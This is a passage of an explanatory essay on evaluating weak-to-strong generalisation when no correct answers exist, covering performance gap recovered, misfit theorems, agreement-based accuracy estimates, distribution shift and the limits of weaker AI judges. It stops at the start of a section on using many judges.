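# Evaluating weak-to-strong generalisation when no judge can check the answers

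## What is being measured, and why the measurement needs correct answers

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from the flawed labels of a less capable supervisor and ends up doing the task better than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned with a future in which people want to train models on work that no person can reliably assess, and the only available labels are partly wrong. They could not study that situation directly, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the future system.

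Weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred if the student scores higher than its supervisor, and checking this requires marking both against correct answers. In an experiment, the researchers have those answers and withhold them from the student, but nobody has them in the uses that motivated the work.

### Training on human judgement

Developers start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. This model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not readily follow instructions, and developers mostly use human judgements to steer it. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several replies to one request and people mark which they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these preferences, so that it can score replies the raters never see. The developers then adjust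 the original model so that its replies score well with the reward model.

This works when the raters can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Does the program do what the user wanted? Does the assistant answer questions about it honestly? Is it safe to run? A rater who cannot follow the program can only reward what looks right. (The number has since gone up: *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) makes the same point with a billion lines.)

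A model that learns from such a rater might pick up the rater's mistakes, since a perfect copy of the rater would fit the labels perfectly. It could do better because, if it can write the code, it presumably already has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only need to point to what it already knows. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a plain-language account of the research, the question is whether the model will follow the supervisor's underlying intent on problems where the labels are incomplete or wrong.

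EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits, errors included, than for the truth. But the student may start out strongly inclined towards the truth, because pretraining has made that concept more salient, or easier for the model to pick up, than the supervisor's peculiar errors. Whether the student learns the truth or copies the supervisor depends on which is stronger, the evidence from the labels or the student's initial inclination, and we can't tell which from the labels.

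### Three training runs

The experiment needs a task, a set of questions and the correct answers to them, which researchers call the ground truth.

The measurement begins with a weak supervisor, a small pretrained model that researchers fine-tune (train further on a particular task) using correct answers. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the small model on one half and had it label the other. Because the small model has never seen the questions it labels, its mistakes come from its own limits rather than from noise that someone added. Each label is a probability ("70% likely to be true") rather than just a verdict.

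Next, the researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on these labels without showing it the ground truth. Finally, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on the ground truth. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, a rough estimate of how well the large model could do the task if its teacher made no mistakes.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that "weak" and "strong" here describe a model's latent potential, meaning what it could do with good training, rather than how well it currently does the task. A strong student that has faithfully learned a weak supervisor's errors is still a strong model, even though it repeats those errors.

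### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues found that the student usually lands somewhere between its supervisor and the ceiling. They express its position as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 percentage points, and the student has closed 15 of them, so the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that copies its supervisor exactly gets 0. The PGR can also be negative, if the student does worse than its supervisor, or greater than 1, if it beats the ceiling model.

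PGR measures the share of a gap that the student recovers, not how reliable the student is. The student in the example has a fairly high PGR of 0.75 but still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. Even with a PGR of 1, it would get a fifth wrong, because the ceiling model does too. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know its accuracy, and probably also where its errors fall.

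All three terms need ground truth. The supervisor's and student's scores are both counts of correct answers on a test. The ceiling needs ground truth twice, once to train the model and once to mark it. In its experiment, EleutherAI divided its data into four parts and could do without ground truth in only two, the questions used to train the student and those used to decide when to stop training it. Researchers also use ground truth, less visibly, when they choose between methods. Burns and colleagues marked their students against it many times while refining their techniques, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

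A student must disagree with its supervisor on some questions to improve on it, but the amount of disagreement doesn't show whether the student is better or worse. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the student disagrees with it on 25. Because the questions are yes-or-no, exactly one of the two is right each time they disagree. If the student is right on 20 of the 25, it gains 20 correct answers and loses 5, for a score of 75, as in the case above. If it is right on only 5, it gains 5 and loses 20, for a score of 45. With the same ceiling of 80, the PGR is 0.75 in the first case and −0.75 in the second. An observer without the answer key sees 75% agreement in both cases.

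Even when correct answers are available, the ratio can mislead if the gap is small. Suppose the supervisor scores 78%, the student 79% and the ceiling model 80%, giving a PGR of 0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the ceiling model had scored 78.5%, the PGR would be 2, and if it had scored 77.5%, the PGR would be −2. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies the same kind of ratio to a different comparison and warns that it can become arbitrarily large when the two ends of the gap nearly coincide. It therefore averages the underlying scores before subtracting and dividing. EleutherAI left four of its 25 datasets out of the analysis because the supervisor, student and ceiling model were all nearly perfect on them, so there was no gap to recover.

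In practice, "ground truth" means the verdict of a source that researchers trust more than the supervisor. For one of their tasks, Burns and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons between replies from ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, and treated whichever reply a human labeller had preferred as the correct answer. That is reasonable when the supervisor is a small language model and people can judge the replies better than it can. But researchers have no such source when the supervisor is already the best judge available.

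### Other ways to deal with a weak judge

Weak-to-strong training is easy to confuse with related methods such as easy-to-hard generalisation. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor labels both easy and hard questions, and the developers accept that some labels are wrong. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are correct but cover only easy questions, and the developers hope the model will apply what it learned to hard ones. Burns and colleagues think it is unclear which method is closer to the situation of people training a superhuman model.

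Unsupervised elicitation is meant to draw out knowledge already in a model without using outside labels. It searches for answers with properties that true answers should have, such as consistency with one another.

Scalable oversight tries to improve the judge rather than the student. For example, a model might criticise another model's output, or break a large problem into pieces small enough for a person to check. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Ansh describes this as an attempt to return to ordinary machine learning, where the labeller is more capable than the learner. Weak-to-strong methods use a less capable labeller and try to get better results from the labels. Ansh would treat the two as one research direction and compare their methods directly, since both aim at good performance on tasks where people struggle to evaluate the labels.

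Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, takes a similar view in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). He thinks either approach would be enough on its own if it worked perfectly, and he expects developers to use both. But he calls applying weak-to-strong training where no ground truth exists a "leap of faith on generalization" and says he is not a fan. He suggests less risky uses, such as training a second model to check one that developers trained by other means.

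The approaches need different things for training, but evaluating any of them requires correct answers. A developer can run unsupervised elicitation without any labels, but won't know how accurate the result is until someone marks a sample of the answers. EleutherAI reaches the same conclusion about its own subject: even if a model happens to generalise as intended, people still need something more reliable than naive human supervision to verify that it has.

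### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

That better signal is harder to get for some tasks than for others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies.

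A fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria, can still be easy to judge. It is hard to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses without trouble, and their labels make good training data. The difficult tasks are those on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

Systematic errors matter because adding more judges does not remove them. If 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, and a larger panel will increase confidence without improving accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible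 medium, the aether. Consulting more physicists with the same training would not have corrected the mistake. The field gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Judging the million-line program involves both kinds of task. Checking whether it passes a given set of tests is crisp, and a machine can do it. Judging whether it does what the user really wanted, or is safe to run, is fuzzy and, at that length, probably hard to supervise as well. So one piece of work can have excellent ground truth for some of its properties and none for others, and a good test score doesn't establish that the program is safe or does what the user wanted.

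### When an error cannot be undone

Physics recovered from its mistaken belief in the aether, and people can often do without a competent judge if they can tolerate being wrong for a while. When someone says a case "matters most", it therefore helps to distinguish whether they mean that the student exceeds every available judge or that an error is irreversible.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, isolates the question of irreversibility in *Low stakes alignment*. He uses "alignment" to mean, roughly, getting an AI system to act as its users would want. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and only its average behaviour over a long time matters. In such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while when it meets something new, but its developers collect the new data and retrain it, which changes its behaviour before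 anything irreversibly bad happens.

He also gives a more formal version. Let the system make T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on what has happened. Christiano's goal is that the total loss, compared with an aligned system, should grow no faster than ρk√T. If T rises from 100 to 10,000, the number of decisions grows a hundredfold and this limit only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it. When ρk is small compared with everything at stake, the limit is reassuring. When a single decision can cost everything, it is empty. (Online learning theory proves limits of this form for a mathematically convenient class of problems that does not include neural networks. For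 those Christiano has an informal argument and says so.)

He calls the other half of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes". A situation of this kind, in which a single error can do serious, irreversible harm, is called a "high-stakes case" here.

Even when the stakes are high, people can test and supervise a model if they can judge its output. Suppose a model proposes doses of a dangerous drug to a pharmacist who can tell a right dose from a wrong one. A wrong dose could kill, but the pharmacist can check each proposal before anyone acts on it, and the developers can score the model on thousands of past cases before it is used with patients. Rare failures remain a serious worry because testing may not cover the cases where they occur, but people could recognise a failure if they saw it.

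A student that exceeds every judge is also manageable up to a point, if its errors do little harm and their effects are easy to see. Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute uses trading as an example in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Developers can train a model to increase the value of a virtual wallet, then of a real one. They can tell from the balance whether the strategy works without understanding it, and a firm that starts with small sums can stop if the strategy fails.

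A condition in Christiano's argument limits this second kind of comfort. Retraining corrects a system only if the developers have a good objective to retrain it on, which requires some way to recognise bad decisions. He warns that even a world of small, reversible decisions could go badly wrong if people cannot understand what the AI is doing. Things would deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which anyone could make sense of. Low stakes give developers more time, but they can replace a competent judge only where the consequences eventually show up in something people can read, such as a bank balance.

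When a student exceeds every judge and its errors are irreversible, neither remedy works. The pharmacist's check fails because no one can tell a good output from a bad one beforehand, and the trader's method fails because the first clear evidence of a mistake may be the disaster itself. Griffin describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients and seeing who survives is very informative but potentially catastrophic. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a patient. Many tasks allow useful steps in between, as with the two wallets, but Griffin suspects that for the alignment of very capable AI there may be no feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

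Bowkis and colleagues focus on the safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely a new system is to be safe to use. Producing one requires people to judge what a large amount of indirect evidence implies, which is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and an estimate that is too optimistic could put a dangerous system into use before anyone notices the error. Developers might want to train an AI model on related tasks that they can mark, then give it part of this work. They would need to know whether its skill carries over to the task they cannot mark. Bowkis and colleagues observe that nobody can measure this directly without a way to evaluate performance on the real task, so any assurance has to come from other kinds of evidence.

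## Theory: what can be inferred about accuracy without correct answers

The earlier example of 75% agreement showed that a better student and a worse one can have the same rate of agreement. For yes-or-no questions, the full range of accuracies that a given rate allows is easy to calculate.

Let w be the share of questions the supervisor gets right, g the share on which student and supervisor agree, and x the share on which both are right. They disagree on 1 − g of the questions, and the supervisor is right on w − x of these, which leaves 1 − g − w + x for the student. Adding the questions both get right gives

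$$\text{student accuracy} = 1 - g - w + 2x$$

Nobody can observe x, the share of questions that the student and supervisor both get right, without the answers. If the supervisor's accuracy is w = 0.70 and the two agree on a share g = 0.75 of the questions, x must lie between 0.45 and 0.70. It can't exceed the supervisor's accuracy, and it can't fall more than 0.25 below it, because the student disagrees with the supervisor on only 25% of the questions. The student's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. With a strong ceiling of 0.95, the same observations are consistent with a performance gap recovered (PGR) anywhere from −1 to 1.

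More agreement narrows the range, since the student's accuracy can differ from w by at most 1 − g.

In practice w is usually unknown too. If all we know is that g = 0.75, the student's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the answer key turns an accuracy of 90% into 10% and leaves every agreement unchanged. To narrow the range, we have to assume something about where the errors fall.

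### The misfit theorem

The best-known assumption of this kind comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student predicts numbers, such as a property of a molecule. Pretraining has given it a fixed internal representation of each input, and training on the weak labels adjusts only a final layer on top. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, and call the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels the misfit. Under certain conditions they prove that

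$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}$$

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. This improvement seems measurable without labels, because anyone can calculate the misfit from the two models' outputs.

For example, two objects weigh 2 kg each, and the supervisor labels them 1 kg and 5 kg. The student learned in pretraining that they weigh the same, so it can only give one number for both, and the number closest to the labels is 3 kg. The supervisor's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the student's is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The misfit between the student's answers and the labels is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, which equals the reduction in error. Geometrically, the student moves from the labels to the nearest point it can reach. If the truth is also within reach, a version of Pythagoras' theorem guarantees that this point is closer to the truth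 than the labels are.

The theorem applies only when the truth is something the student could learn. If the objects really weigh 1 kg and 5 kg, the labels, the student's answer and the misfit of 4 stay the same, but the supervisor's error is now 0 and the student's is 4. The misfit now equals the amount by which the student's error exceeds the supervisor's.

Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in an experiment by giving the better representation to the supervisor and the worse one to the student. The misfit then matched the amount of accuracy the student lost. They also got a reversal without swapping the models, by pretraining both on much less data (5 tasks with 250 examples each, down from 10 tasks with 2,000 each). This left the eight-layer student with a worse representation than its two-layer supervisor. So a developer can't tell from model size alone whether disagreement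 means the student is more or less accurate than its supervisor.

The set of predictors the student can learn must also be convex, meaning that a blend of any two of them is in the set as well. Imagine a student that can only answer 0 or 10. The truth is 0 and the supervisor says 6, so the nearest permitted answer is 10. The squared error goes up from 36 to 100, although the truth was within reach. (In three synthetic tests with non-convex sets the gain still tracked the misfit closely, so this failure isn't automatic.)

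Even when every condition holds, the theorem covers only squared error, and accuracy can fall while squared error improves. For example, a supervisor might give probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 to three true statements. If anything above 0.5 counts as a "yes", the supervisor gets two of the three right. A student that has to give all three the same probability will settle on 0.4. It gets all three wrong, even though its average squared error is 0.36, against 0.44 for the supervisor. The difference between the two errors is exactly the misfit of 0.08.

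Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for cases where the number of labels is finite and the student can't quite represent the true function. This version adds error terms, one of which depends on the strong ceiling, meaning how well the student could have done if trained on correct answers. Estimating that term therefore requires ground truth. The extra terms are also not always small. On ESOL, a dataset of molecular solubilities, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89 for one pair of models, which is impossible for a squared error. The student's actual error was 1.39.

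### Other losses, weaker conditions

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy and to a wider family of losses called Bregman divergences. Its method swaps the labels and the student's probabilities in the usual training objective. It also blends many output layers (100 in the experiments) to bring the set of possible students closer to convex.

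On language and image datasets, Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that the loss fell as the misfit grew. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so treating it as a guaranteed improvement would overestimate the gain. They attribute much of this discrepancy to the strong models being unable to fully match the ground truth, since these models made errors even after training on correct answers. The gain matched the misfit better when they compared both models with the best strong model's predictions instead of the ground truth. They also note that their theorem gives no guarantee about accuracy.

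In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) obtain an inequality of the same form without assuming convexity or that the student can represent the truth, but it has an extra term. For squared error, this term is the student's typical distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from an average over all the supervisors that could have produced this student. If the student matches that average, the term is zero and the gain is at least the misfit.

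Xu and colleagues' inequality is hard to apply because one factor depends on the correct answers, and they say the other is generally not computable. They suggest training several supervisors and averaging them as a substitute for the second factor. The inequality also holds only on average over repeated training runs, whereas a developer has to decide about one student. The newer theorem has weaker conditions, but I don't think it is any easier to use for measuring accuracy.

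### Comparing several models

Adding more models isn't enough by itself to infer accuracy without correct answers. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) study AI agents that screen items for a human assessor and perceive each item through a shared representation. They prove that the pattern of the agents' outputs can't be used to distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, however many agents there are. If the shared representation determines the verdict, the same outputs are consistent with any accuracy from 0 to 1.

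The models' accuracies can, however, be recovered from unlabelled data if their errors are independent, meaning that among questions with the same true answer, one model's mistakes carry no information about another's. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) states this condition, and Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove the result in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*.

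The simplest case needs only three models, each equally accurate on true and false statements. Let models i and j have accuracies p_i and p_j. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

which rearranges to

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three pairs of models give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the agreement rates are 0.62, 0.66 and 0.74, then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.24 × 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.16. Assuming the models do better than chance, p₁ is 0.7, and the other two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.9.

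If three models agree with each other 90% of the time, the same calculation puts the accuracy of each at about 95%. But if they share many mistakes, each could be right only 60% of the time and still agree with the others this often. The calculation would then measure how closely each model follows their common answer, whether or not that answer is true.

Independence is especially implausible in weak-to-strong training, because the student learns from the supervisor's labels. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors* gives advisers who never communicated as an example of nearly independent judges, and a student and its supervisor are far from that case.

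*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints between tasks. If an animal can't be both a cat and a dog, answering "yes" to both "Is it a cat?" and "Is it a dog?" means at least one answer is wrong. The paper's estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four datasets. But a set of answers can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong.

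In recent experiments, agreement among models tracked their accuracy closely, but shared errors can make agreement misleading. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three language models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings, and their agreement correlated with their accuracy at 0.94. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports an even closer match, 0.998, between models' accuracy on eye-test charts and their agreement with the majority. However, it warns that the models share a tendency to answer "right", so on a chart where every symbol points right, they would agree because of that bias rather than because they had read the symbols.

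The match was much worse on a fuzzier task. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why pupils were struggling in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. Someone who saw only the models' answers would have thought the diagnoses were fairly reliable.

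### From questions with answers to questions without

Developers often have correct answers to some questions but not to the ones they care about. For example, they may be able to grade a model on easy problems but want to know how accurate it is on hard ones. This difference between the data used to develop or test a model and the data it is applied to later is called distribution shift.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new questions. If the model gets 90% of the marked questions right, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of its answers to those questions exceed. If 75% of its answers to the new questions exceed the same level, its estimated accuracy on them is 75%. In the paper's tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate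 as those from earlier methods, but the method fails if the model becomes confidently wrong on the new questions.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement among many neural networks to estimate their accuracy on new questions. It plots how often each pair of networks agrees on familiar questions against how often the pair agrees on the new ones. When these points fall on a straight line, the networks' accuracies usually fall on nearly the same line (after a standard rescaling). Developers can draw the line without new labels and use it to convert a network's known accuracy on familiar questions into an estimate for the new ones. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

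If the agreements don't form a line, the method may be unreliable. This happened with images of cancer tissue, where accuracy on the familiar images was also a poor guide to accuracy on the new ones. But this warning isn't always enough. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that the method systematically overestimates performance when models rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. A weak supervisor's habits could become such a pattern for every student trained on its labels.

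Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. Even if we know everything about the old questions and their answers, and which new questions will come up, we can identify an arbitrary model's accuracy only if our assumptions determine how the new questions relate to their answers. Otherwise, two different answer keys could fit everything we know, and a model that follows one of them would be perfect under that key but wrong under the other wherever the two differ.

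A made-up clinic shows how this can happen with ordinary data. A model diagnoses flu whenever a patient coughs. Last year half the patients had flu, and 90% of those with flu coughed, as did 30% of the rest, so the model was 80% accurate. This year the share of patients who cough has risen from 60% to 78%. If flu has become more common, and patients with and without it cough at the same rates as before, the model is now 86% accurate. If instead the chance of having flu is unchanged both for patients who cough and for those who don't, the model is about 78% accurate. The records of who coughed fit both explanations, and collecting more of them won't show which is right.

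One reasonable response is to let a learner reject new data when it can't certify that its performance will carry over. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) builds on a line of work that takes this approach. Such a certificate still depends on assumptions about the answers. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a case in which two possibilities differ only in how the new data should be labelled, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

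Random checks avoid these assumptions. In one of Chang and Zhang's examples, AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts. If the experts also judge 192 of the other 800, chosen at random, they can estimate how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed to within 50 papers (5% of the collection), with 95% confidence. The number of checks doesn't grow with the number of reviewers. But this works because the experts' verdict defines what counts as acceptable, and there are no such experts to check a student that exceeds every judge.

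### When a student should beat its supervisor

Another approach is to work out what makes students surpass their supervisors, then look for those causes in a new case. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates the supervisor's error into variance, which comes from the particular data it was trained on, and bias, which is systematic. In the simple networks it analyses, if variance dominates, a student's error can always shrink faster with more data than the supervisor's. The student can also reduce bias, but only under narrower conditions.

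Developers could estimate the variance without correct answers by training several supervisors on different samples and measuring how much their labels differ. The bias would remain unknown, because it is the distance from the average label to the truth.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in the best case the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. Cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to about a hundredth. They also find conditions under which the student's improvement over the supervisor is smaller or absent.

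Too many weak labels can also prevent a student from outperforming its supervisor. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student and supervisor that are the same kind of linear model. The student outperforms the supervisor only when the number of weak labels falls within a particular range (in some cases, two separate ranges). It learns too little if it has too few labels and reproduces the supervisor's errors if it has too many. A developer can count the labels, but the limits of the range depend on how noisy the supervisor's training data were, and estimating that noise requires some knowledge of the correct answers.

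These models leave out most of what pretraining does. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, represent the correct concept as a direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct answers. Pretraining helps by starting it close enough to the right direction for training to pull it closer. If d is the student's distance from the truth, the strength of this pull is at least

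$$\mu d^2 - \phi d$$

where μ describes how strongly correct labels would pull the student in, and φ is a limit on how far the supervisor's bias can distort the training signal. The expression is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a distance set by the supervisor's bias.

Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints of the language models Pythia and OLMo, saved at different stages of pretraining. Early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors and later ones succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition between them. This supports the idea that pretraining matters, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a given model has passed the transition on a task nobody can mark. One of the theory's conditions concerns the learning rate, which is easy to check. But the theory also requires both the pretrained model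 and the supervisor to be sufficiently aligned with the correct concept, and neither alignment can be measured without knowing that concept.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has narrowed the correct concept down to a small region without identifying it. They prove that a weak supervisor specialised in the task can then lead the student to the right direction while the student keeps its other abilities. The theory explains how weak labels draw out what a model learned in pretraining. However, the guaranteed error can't fall below a floor that includes the supervisor's own error, so the theory doesn't establish that the student will be more accurate than its supervisor on the task itself.

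*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) offers the closest thing to a usable check. It compares the two models' internal representations to find the overlap between what the supervisor can't capture and what the student can. The supervisor's errors in this overlap are the ones that keep the student from performing as well as it could. The size of the overlap can be calculated without labels for the task, and in experiments with 52 language models it correlated strongly with how well the students did.

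That could help a developer choose between supervisors. But the theory behind it concerns the gap between the student and the ceiling model, so a small gap means high accuracy only if the ceiling model is accurate. Xue and colleagues consider it plausible that a superhuman model trained on correct answers would be nearly perfect, but this can't be tested on a task for which nobody has correct answers.

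## Judges weaker than the system they judge

When nobody has the answer key, a judge can mark the answers instead. The judge might be a person, but developers often use another language model, which can mark a hundred thousand answers cheaply. Some of its verdicts will be wrong, but the measurement can still be useful if the size of the error is known, just as a scale that reads two kilos too high is useful to someone who knows that it does. Someone has to measure the judge's error, though, and it may differ between the models it judges.

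A weaker judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 90, because it shares 70 correct answers and 20 mistakes with the judge. B scores only 80, because each question that B gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against it.

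Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if the models correctly answer every question the judge does. Real models don't meet that condition exactly, but when Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged ten leading models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it still got their ranking badly wrong.

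A judge that agrees with the true marks 90% of the time can still rank two models in the wrong order, because it could overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate the other's by 10. Without further assumptions, only a difference of more than 20 points would show which model is better, and leading models often differ by only a few points.

### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

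If developers have true marks for some of the answers, they can use them to correct the judge. Suppose a judge marks 100,000 answers and passes 86% of them. For another 1,000 answers, the developers also have the true marks. The judge passes 85% of these, but only 79% are correct, so it is 6 points too generous. Subtracting 6 from 86 gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. In general,

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average} + \text{average of (true mark} - \text{judge's mark)}$$

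where the first average covers the large set and the second covers the answers with true marks. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, provided both sets are random samples of the same kind of answer. A poor judge makes it noisier, though, so a refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts track the truth badly.

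The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true marks. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each true label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. If ρ² is 0.9, the judge can stretch 100 true labels to do the work of 1,000. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can get more out of the same random samples, if it treats the judge and the questions as black boxes.

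They then prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true marks at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, so the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed. A test that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

The limit exists because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it judges. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 200 mistakes. The most useful such judge rejects all 200 wrong answers but also 200 correct ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Its ρ² is 0.375, which reduces the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 625. The least useful judge passes every answer. Its verdicts are right 80% of the time, but they carry no information about which answers are wrong, so they save no labels.

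Without true labels, there is nothing to average in the correction's second term, so only the judge's score remains, and its bias is unknown.

The savings Dorner and colleagues measured were mostly smaller than the limit. On MMLU, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot replies, GPT-4 came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. In earlier applications of the method, the gain rarely exceeded 50%. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor was still below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

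A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model can save more, raising the limit from two to twenty. This can happen when judging a task is much easier than doing it, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. But no such judge is available when the student exceeds them all, and the proof applies to human markers as much as to language models.

### Where bounds on a judge's errors come from

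Another approach is to limit how bad the judge could be. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) jointly estimates a model's failure rate, the share of failures the judge catches, and the share of good answers it wrongly flags.

The estimate of a model's failure rate depends heavily on how often the judge catches failures and how often it wrongly flags good answers. Suppose a judge flags 10% of all answers and catches 80% of the failures. If it wrongly flags 2% of the good answers, the true failure rate is about 10%. If it wrongly flags 8% of them, the failure rate is under 3%. Measuring the judge's error rates more precisely therefore narrows the range of possible failure rates for the model.

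Shen and colleagues use the same small set of human-labelled answers to estimate the failure rate and to set ranges for the judge's error rates. They count how often the judge was right on that set and calculate an interval that should contain each error rate with 75% probability. The method therefore still needs human labels, but it makes better use of them. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, it reduced the average squared error of the estimate by up to about 9%. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

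The main experiments also used judges much larger than the models they judged. An 8-billion-parameter model judged one with half a billion, and a 70-billion-parameter model judged one with 7 billion. The method also gives up some protection, because if the fixed bounds on the judge's error rates exclude the true values, collecting more data doesn't remove the resulting bias.

### Why more judges don't solve the problem

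In the earlier example, a majority vote among 101 people was very accurate when their mistakes were independent and no better than one person when they weren't. Several studies have measured where language models fall between those extremes.

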